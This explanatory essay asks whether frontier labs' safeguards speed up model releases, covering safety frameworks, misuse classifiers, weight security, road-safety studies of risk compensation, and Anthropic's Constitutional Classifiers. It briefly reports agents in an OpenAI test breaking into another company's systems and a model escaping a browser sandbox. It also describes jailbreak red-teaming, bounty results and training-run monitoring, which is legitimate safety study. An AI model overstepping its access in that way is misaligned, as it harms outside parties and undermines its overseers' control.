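# Do safeguards and security work at frontier AI labs speed up the deployment of more capable models?

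## What must a frontier lab have in place before it releases a model?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. A safeguard makes a model harder to misuse or steal, or limits the harm it can do, but it does not make the model more capable. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy its most dangerous models "until we've built safeguards" that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. This makes the safeguards a condition of releasing those models to customers or the public.

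If a lab may sell a model only once a certain protection works, an engineer who gets it working a month early seems to bring the sale forward by a month, which is awkward for people who build safeguards. Whether this happens depends partly on the lab's circumstances, such as whether it would really have waited and whether anything else was holding up the release. It also depends on whether the lab's rule covers training or only public release, and labs differ on this. A rule about public release leaves the lab free to train the model and use it in-house, so finishing the safeguards changes when customers get it and perhaps little else. If the rule covers training, safeguards work can let the lab train more capable models sooner, which is a much larger effect.

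### Weights, classifiers and jailbreaks

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Customers of the big labs normally don't have a copy. They send requests to the lab's computers, which lets the lab put checks between the customer and the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those checks, and may also be able to remove the safeguards that the lab trained into the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the possible removal of these safeguards as the reason for guarding weights closely.

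The main check on customers is a misuse classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the design Anthropic planned in October 2024, one classifier reads the customer's request and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the customer doesn't have to wait for a check of the whole text (Anthropic, 2026). Slower checks run afterwards, when a small, cheap model can skim the traffic and flag anything suspicious for a stronger model to review.

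People try to get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that defeat them. Universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests, are more serious because many people can copy one that a single person finds. Anthropic reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that large numbers of people are more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

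No lab stops every attempt to misuse its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the classifiers to catch. Classifiers can also block harmless requests by mistake, an error called a false positive. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate work, including some with no apparent link to cybersecurity. A classifier that stops attacks well may therefore still need a good deal of work before customers will tolerate it.

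Preventing theft of a model's weights takes ordinary computer security, taken further than usual. Anthropic's 2024 plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, making that access expire, planting decoy weights to expose intruders, and sweeping its premises for listening devices. Labs describe their security using a scale of levels from the research organisation RAND, on which a higher level means defence against a stronger attacker. Google DeepMind uses levels from "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, up to 4, which involves isolating the weights and hardening the data centre. Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), covers protection against both weapons misuse and theft by sophisticated non-state attackers.

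### From the test to the decision

METR, the evaluation organisation that introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, compared those of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine state conditions under which the company would halt plans to deploy, and eight state conditions for halting development. METR made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

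The lab starts with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use an AI model to cause severe harm, and uses it to decide what to test. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It also sets alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next full assessment. Later versions of the same model get a new assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the reasoning behind the earlier assessment.

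Tests alone rarely establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI uses cheap automated tests to approximate the real danger, then brings in experts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the highest level of cybersecurity danger for Astra. By 1 September it had confirmed that level, after experts watched Astra break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

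The lab compares these results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The three labs set nearly the same first threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI asks whether it gives novices meaningful help in making known agents, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it could add harm on a severe scale by helping people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. With these baselines, a model can cross a threshold even if a competitor's product already offers the same help.

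Next, the lab needs safeguards, and tests in which hired attackers try to break them. Someone must then decide whether to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside reviewers may publish criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, but they cannot stop a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

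A lab can also release a model to only some users. Under trusted access, vetted users get a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which went to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. Where a lab would otherwise have made a small release, better safeguards let more people use the model but may not change the date of its first release.

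### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels in each, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

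In biology, a High model helps a novice make a known agent, while a Critical one helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help. In cybersecurity, a High model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human guidance. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, while a Critical one fully automates AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

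Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs security controls during development. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three fields, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

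So at the Critical level, safeguards work has to come before capability work. In August 2026, OpenAI had already slowed its training after a security incident in which agents running one of its tests broke into another company's systems, and it was now also worried about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company let Astra's training and tests continue where they met new security rules and kept many others paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The people who built the isolation and monitoring helped get a more capable model back into training, which is different from helping to sell a finished one. OpenAI also decides when such a halt ends, because it writes the Critical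 standard itself.

The new rules on training go beyond the 2025 text. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and more separation between risky work and the internet. It monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

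OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework to bring these measures together, but it still used the 2025 definition when it rated Astra in September. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which groups its safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release.

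When the 2025 version appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the labs' safety policies, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because OpenAI's leadership decides what "sufficiently minimize" means. Still, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release under that same wording, so a rule's vague wording does not show that it has no effect.

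### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit about what its conditions do not cover. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for significant but lesser risks. If a model reaches either kind of level for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before deploying it externally. A Critical Capability Level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The framework states that this requirement does not apply to internal deployment or further development. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal uses, but not further development.

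Security for the weights is the exception, since the framework makes it part of the test for continuing to develop a model as well as for deploying it. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, level 3 for those that substantially accelerate AI progress and level 4 for those that can replace its own research teams, but it may accept less if its protection matches what others apply to similar models. Similarly, if another company already offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may count the misuse risk added by its own release as low, which can lower the standard its safeguards staff have to meet.

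Anthropic's policy, last revised on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the second list unilaterally. For models past the first weapons threshold, it commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones in place. This still works as a condition of release, because releasing such a model without them would break that commitment.

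The next threshold covers models that could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists in developing new kinds of weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry than it commits to meeting itself. That standard would probably require security at around RAND's level 4.

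Anthropic explicitly promises to delay only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or those that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The promise covers two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it "would strongly consider" a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, earlier versions of the policy contained a general commitment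 to pause when adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic says it made the change because, if one careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.

Anthropic publishes general risk reports every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. When it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes an analysis of that model. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days of that conclusion, so internal use can begin before the analysis is done.

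| | Before or during training | Before internal use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay only for a "highly capable" model, in two defined situations | No general gate; a risk analysis may follow within 30 days | ASL-3 protections or better for models past the weapons thresholds |
| OpenAI | Security controls at High; safeguards or a halt at Critical; isolation and monitoring rules since August 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity; a blocking alignment evaluation for Astra-class models | Misuse safeguards at High in biology and cybersecurity, and stronger ones at Critical |
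| Google DeepMind | Adequate security for the weights | Risk review for high-risk uses, on research and misalignment dangers only | Risk review for every tracked or critical level, with a safety case at critical levels |

### What the law requires

These frameworks are promises that the companies wrote, interpret and can change. According to GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

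SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, and no state official has to approve a release. But a company that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law, and California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

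Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies also set their own risk limits, and the regulator holds them to those limits. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

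So it matters a great deal which document counts as the legal one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own practice, which in places goes further than the law. The legal document repeats the High and Critical definitions for biology almost word for word as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. It also covers smaller disasters, from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But the instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents. An attorney general who wanted to enforce one of the stronger promises would probably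 have to show first that it belongs to the framework the law covers.

At the US federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Under the order's terms, this involves no licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, including Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. A lab may therefore have to wait for the government even after it has put in place every safeguard its own framework requires.

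## Do better brakes make cars go faster?

The idea that a restraint can raise speed is older than AI. Joseph Schumpeter used it in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) to defend big companies against economists who condemned them for fixing prices and holding back output. He argued that long-term investment is risky because a new product or technology can ruin it at any moment, and that few firms will take that risk without some protection. Economists accepted patents and long contracts as protection, and Schumpeter thought many of the practices they condemned served the same purpose. In his view, such practices restrict output today but protect a longer expansion, and this is no stranger than saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes".

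Schumpeter meant that protection causes growth, because he thought some of the largest plans would never start without it. But he also wrote that the net effect depends on the case, and that a cartel system covering the whole economy might "sabotage all progress". The protection he described was for investors and did nothing for the people their investments might harm, who matter much more in the debate about AI.

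Arati Prabhakar, then President Biden's chief science adviser, applied the comparison to AI regulation at a conference in July 2023. Critics warned that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China. She replied that good regulation is "sort of like having brakes on a car" and "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control", according to Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages*.

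Others have since used the brakes analogy about companies that adopt AI. Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School, quoted in *AI Governance* (2026), said that the fastest cars need the best brakes. Adrian Joseph, a British technologist and company director, uses a Formula 1 car in *Embracing AI without the risk*. He describes a large company he worked with that discovered serious security risks when it was well into a data and AI project. Fixing them delayed the project by six months. This example supports a modest version of the claim, that early safety work can prevent a longer delay later.

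Public statements by people at frontier labs that their own safeguards let the lab go faster are hard to find. The closest is a remark Anthropic's Jack Clark made to CNN in June 2026, and it is almost the opposite. MacDailyNews' *Anthropic urges AI industry to develop ‘brake pedal’ as self-improving systems approach* (2026) reported him saying that in the car AI companies are driving, "all I have is a gas pedal", with no brake pedal. By a brake he meant a way to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic already had misuse classifiers at the time, so he evidently did not count them as brakes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly uses "building the brakes" to mean creating the option to hold back more capable AI if the evidence of danger grows.

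### Stopping within 60 metres

Suppose a driver can see 60 metres of clear road and insists on being able to stop within it. He takes one second to react, and during that second the car keeps its speed. If the speed is v, the reaction time is t and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, then

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

If the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s², the driver can go up to 18.3 m/s (about 66 km/h) and still stop within a total of 60 metres. Brakes twice as strong raise that limit to 24 m/s (about 86 km/h), an increase of 31%. The limit doesn't double because braking distance grows with the square of speed and better brakes don't shorten the driver's reaction time.

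| Brakes | Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on hitting an obstacle that appears 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 18.3 m/s | 60 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m/s | 39 m | Stops in time |
| 8 m/s² | 21 m/s | 49 m | 11.7 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 24 m/s | 60 m | 17.9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 24 m/s | 96 m | 21.2 m/s |

A driver who uses the whole benefit of better brakes to drive faster is no safer. He still needs 60 metres to stop, so he hits the same obstacles as before, but harder. If something appears too close for him to brake, the crash has about 73% more energy, since energy also grows with the square of speed. If it appears 40 metres ahead, he has time to start braking in either case, but the crash has twice the energy it would have had at the old speed with the old brakes.

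But if he speeds up only to 21 m/s, he travels 15% faster than before and still hits that obstacle a little more slowly than he would have with the old brakes. So better brakes can leave a driver safer, just as safe or less safe, depending on how much faster he chooses to go.

### What drivers do with the extra safety

In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks argued that a driver with better brakes soon learns the car's new stopping distance and then allows only the same relative margin as before. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, contrasts this with a 1949 reply by the statistician Reuben Smeed. Smeed agreed that drivers would nearly always respond somewhat in this way, but he saw no reason why their response should exactly cancel the safety benefit.

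Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk once protected, which cancels part or all of the protection. Evans expresses the possibilities in a formula:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour

If f is 0, people drive as before and the device has the full effect engineers predicted. At −1, changes in how people drive cancel the whole gain, and below −1 the device does net harm. If f is above 0, people become more careful, which is why Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" and called the effect "human behavior feedback".

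The best-known claim that f is close to −1 comes from the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *The effects of automobile safety regulation*. In the 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* lists seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. He concluded that the offset was "virtually complete", because the rules saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

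This result has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's The effects of automobile safety regulation*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths he should have separated, including those of motorcyclists, and had used poor proxies. After correcting for this, Robertson found that the rules had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used much more detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp"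 it.

Peltzman now calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of drivers' response. That is roughly true of Crandall and Graham, but less true of Robertson.

A trial in Munich tested brakes more directly. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops in a shorter distance. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl report randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without these brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing risk homeostasis, the theory that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour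 to return to it. If the theory is right, anti-lock brakes can't reduce accidents for long, because they don't change how much risk drivers will accept.

The random assignment matters because reckless drivers may be more likely to buy cars with good brakes, which would make the brakes look dangerous. According to Evans, an earlier forecast was that fitting anti-lock brakes to every German car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In Munich, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total. On snow and ice, for instance, their drivers were so much less careful that the brakes could not make up for it. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

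Evans points out that the extra crashes in the trial were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced total harm, though by less than the engineers had expected. The trial therefore doesn't prove that drivers cancel out the whole benefit of better brakes, although people often cite it as proof. It also covered only taxi drivers in one city, who may not drive like everyone else.

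Later American data looked similar. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that cars with anti-lock brakes had more single-vehicle crashes, which almost cancelled out their advantage in other kinds of crash. This doesn't necessarily mean that drivers took more risks. In Britain, the transport research laboratory TRL found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that many people could not use the system properly, perhaps because they did not press the pedal hard enough.

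Other devices give different results. For compulsory seat belts, Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, meaning almost no offset and perhaps a little extra care. In an experiment he ran with a colleague in 1976, drivers had to judge the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. A more powerful engine gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than those without, but still kept a larger margin against skidding. At the other extreme, a five-year American study found that pedestrians were about twice as likely to be hit by a car at painted crossings as at unpainted ones, presumably because the paint made them feel safer than they were.

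Recent research is just as mixed. A 2023 review of bicycle helmet studies, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, found no clear evidence that helmets make cyclists reckless. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, compared a year's speeding tickets for 2.6 million Israeli cars. Models with collision, pedestrian or lane-departure warnings had roughly 11 to 14% more tickets, but only where the drivers also tended to break other rules. Since the cars weren't randomly assigned, people who like to speed may have chosen those models.

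Drivers seem to compensate most for changes they can feel as they drive, such as more grip or acceleration, and least for protection that only matters in a crash. Complete compensation is possible but uncommon.

### How far the comparison fits an AI lab

Drivers decide how fast to go mostly by feel, and risk homeostasis theory has to assume that they carry a target level of risk in their heads. A frontier lab writes something like that target down in its safety framework, and the people who decide on a release know exactly which safeguards they have. Labs might therefore respond to better safeguards more predictably than drivers respond to better brakes. But the framework sets a threshold, so once a safeguard is good enough to permit a release, improving it further does not bring that release forward. The improvement only adds protection, unless the lab uses it to justify releasing something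 riskier.

Drivers and AI labs also differ in who gets hurt. A driver can be hurt in his own crash, which gives him a reason to slow down when his brakes are bad. A lab that releases a model capable of helping somebody make a biological weapon mainly puts other people at risk. This gives the lab less reason to wait for safeguards, but it also weakens the case for risk compensation, because someone who never worried about crashing has no caution to relax when he gets better brakes. If such a lab waits, it will be because of its own rules, the law, its customers or its reputation.

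Even with cars, part of the benefit of better brakes goes to other people. Using German accident data, Matthes (2010) found that anti-lock brakes reduce the damage when another driver causes the accident, so drivers left to themselves would probably buy too few. Misuse classifiers mostly protect people who are neither the lab nor its customers, so the same reasoning suggests that a lab would spend too little on them unless something forced it to. Peltzman's pattern, in which the people inside the car gain safety and pedestrians lose it, does not fully apply here because the classifier protects the people outside, although they also bear whatever danger remains after the release.

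In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies risk compensation using a model in which three labs race towards AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each lab gains from arriving early and counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise the share of their computing power that goes into more capable models from 50% to 61%, because a month of delay reduces risk less when there is less danger ahead, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the safety gain. Labs bound by a common rule also speed up, though from a far slower pace, and their risk still falls.

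These figures illustrate how compensation could work but don't measure it. Gan takes the 75% and several other inputs from a scenario, and the catastrophe he models is a loss of control over AI, which misuse classifiers do little to prevent. Still, the offset in his model is partial, as in most of the road studies, even though he assumes that labs ignore most of the harm they might cause.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, worry that safety measures could make an eventual AI disaster worse by delaying it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Similarly, if AI is sure to fail disastrously at some point, and a more powerful AI would fail worse, then safety measures that postpone the first failure make that failure worse. They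 consider several replies, including that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, or that some measures reduce the harm instead of delaying it. They doubt that safety can keep ahead of the danger, since it depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the fall being certain. Brakes prevent some crashes, and if safeguards can prevent some disasters, one has to weigh those against any that become worse. One would judge whether an earlier release with safeguards raises or lowers total risk in the same way.

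The comparison is weakest on what the safeguard does. A brake stops the car, whereas a misuse classifier blocks some customer requests while the model serves the rest, and no setting of the classifier would slow the training of the model's successor. The equivalent of a brake is a lab's ability and willingness to withdraw a model or halt training, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Security work is closer to Prabhakar's version of the comparison, since it helped OpenAI restart training.

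### Permitting speed and causing it

"Brakes let cars go faster" can mean that brakes permit more speed or cause it. A safeguard permits more speed if it makes a given speed less dangerous, which almost any working safeguard does. It causes more speed only if somebody would have gone more slowly without it.

The driver who insisted on stopping within 60 metres was going as fast as his rule allowed, so better brakes caused him to speed up. Suppose another driver was already doing 24 m/s with the weak brakes and needed 96 metres to stop. Better brakes cut that to 60 metres. If he keeps to the same speed, the whole benefit is added safety. The same is true for a driver stuck behind a lorry at 15 m/s, because the lorry limits his speed and his brakes do not.

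A lab that would hold back a finished model until a classifier works is like the careful driver. A lab that would have released the model anyway is more like the driver already doing 24 m/s, and one still waiting for the government to agree is like the driver stuck behind the lorry. So safeguards staff speed up releases most at the labs that take their own rules most seriously. Even at those labs, they are shortening a delay that the rules created, and a lab with no such rules could have released the same model sooner.

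## Did the ASL-3 safeguards make it possible to release Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway because its policy required them in cases of doubt. Under the version then in force, Anthropic could release a model with the older, weaker ASL-2 protections only if it could show that the model was well below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and had to put ASL-3 in place and check that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4.

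The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. It had improved on some tests related to biological weapons but was still far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3. After that launch, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not the model turned out to need them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Opus 4, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

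Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, did not claim to know that Opus 4 was risky, but he told the journalist Billy Perrigo that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). So Anthropic could either find better evidence that the model was safe without the new protections, or release it with them.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

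The most important protection was a set of misuse classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The rules include permitted topics because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones tends to block too much.

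A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes many questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and rephrase these, add simulated jailbreaks and ordinary harmless text, and train classifiers on the result. To address a different danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

The classifier that reads the model's answer as it appears has to judge something it has only partly seen. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer has T tokens, training minimises

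loss = λ × text loss + penalty(p₁) + penalty(p₂) + … + penalty(p_T)

where p₁ is the classifier's estimate, after one token, of the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, p₂ is its estimate after two, and so on. If the answer is in fact harmful, the penalty is −log p, so an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.3. If the answer is harmless, the penalty is −log(1 − p). The classifier pays at every token, so it learns to predict early on where an answer is heading. The text loss measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts.

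The system cuts off the answer once the estimate passes a set limit. With a lower limit, it catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

### From 44% to 0.05%

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that strongly favored security over convenience. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten weapons questions. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but no single submission got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

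The researchers then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new limits. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers added about 19 refusals, or 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. With the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

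These good results come from different systems. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked the practical version. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them went on to do so on all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

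The classifiers that guarded Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic made them smaller than the ones in the public challenge and tuned them to refuse fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be easier to beat. In Anthropic's own tests, however, the release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack.

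The fall in false positives probably mattered as much to the release of Opus 4 as the resistance to attack. The prototype showed that classifiers could in principle stop universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic could not have deployed it to paying customers. Engineers then made the classifiers smaller and less prone to false positives. Their work added little protection over the prototype, but without it Anthropic could not have used the classifiers to meet the condition of release.

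A version that needs much less computation followed in January 2026. It first screens all traffic with a simple check on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway as it writes. Anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier that sees the question and the answer together. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers this closer look, so that stage can be oversensitive without annoying users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Opus 4's traffic. In a month of testing on traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of harmless requests. That is about 500 mistaken refusals per million harmless requests, compared with about 3,800 for the 2025 research version. Testers spent 1,700 hours on the new system and found one serious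 weakness, but no universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 system. Sharma and colleagues had presented the same overhead as proof that the system was viable. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with classifiers eight months before the more efficient version appeared, so the older version's overhead must have been tolerable. The improvements cannot have brought that launch forward, but they made the safeguard easier to keep and to extend to other models.

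### What counted as good enough

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to stop everything, and it planned to find and fix the gaps. Slower checks could catch what the classifiers missed, but only after the customer had the answer. A bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. According to Perrigo, it had turned up one by launch, which Anthropic fixed, and the finder received $25,000. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for other jailbreaks.

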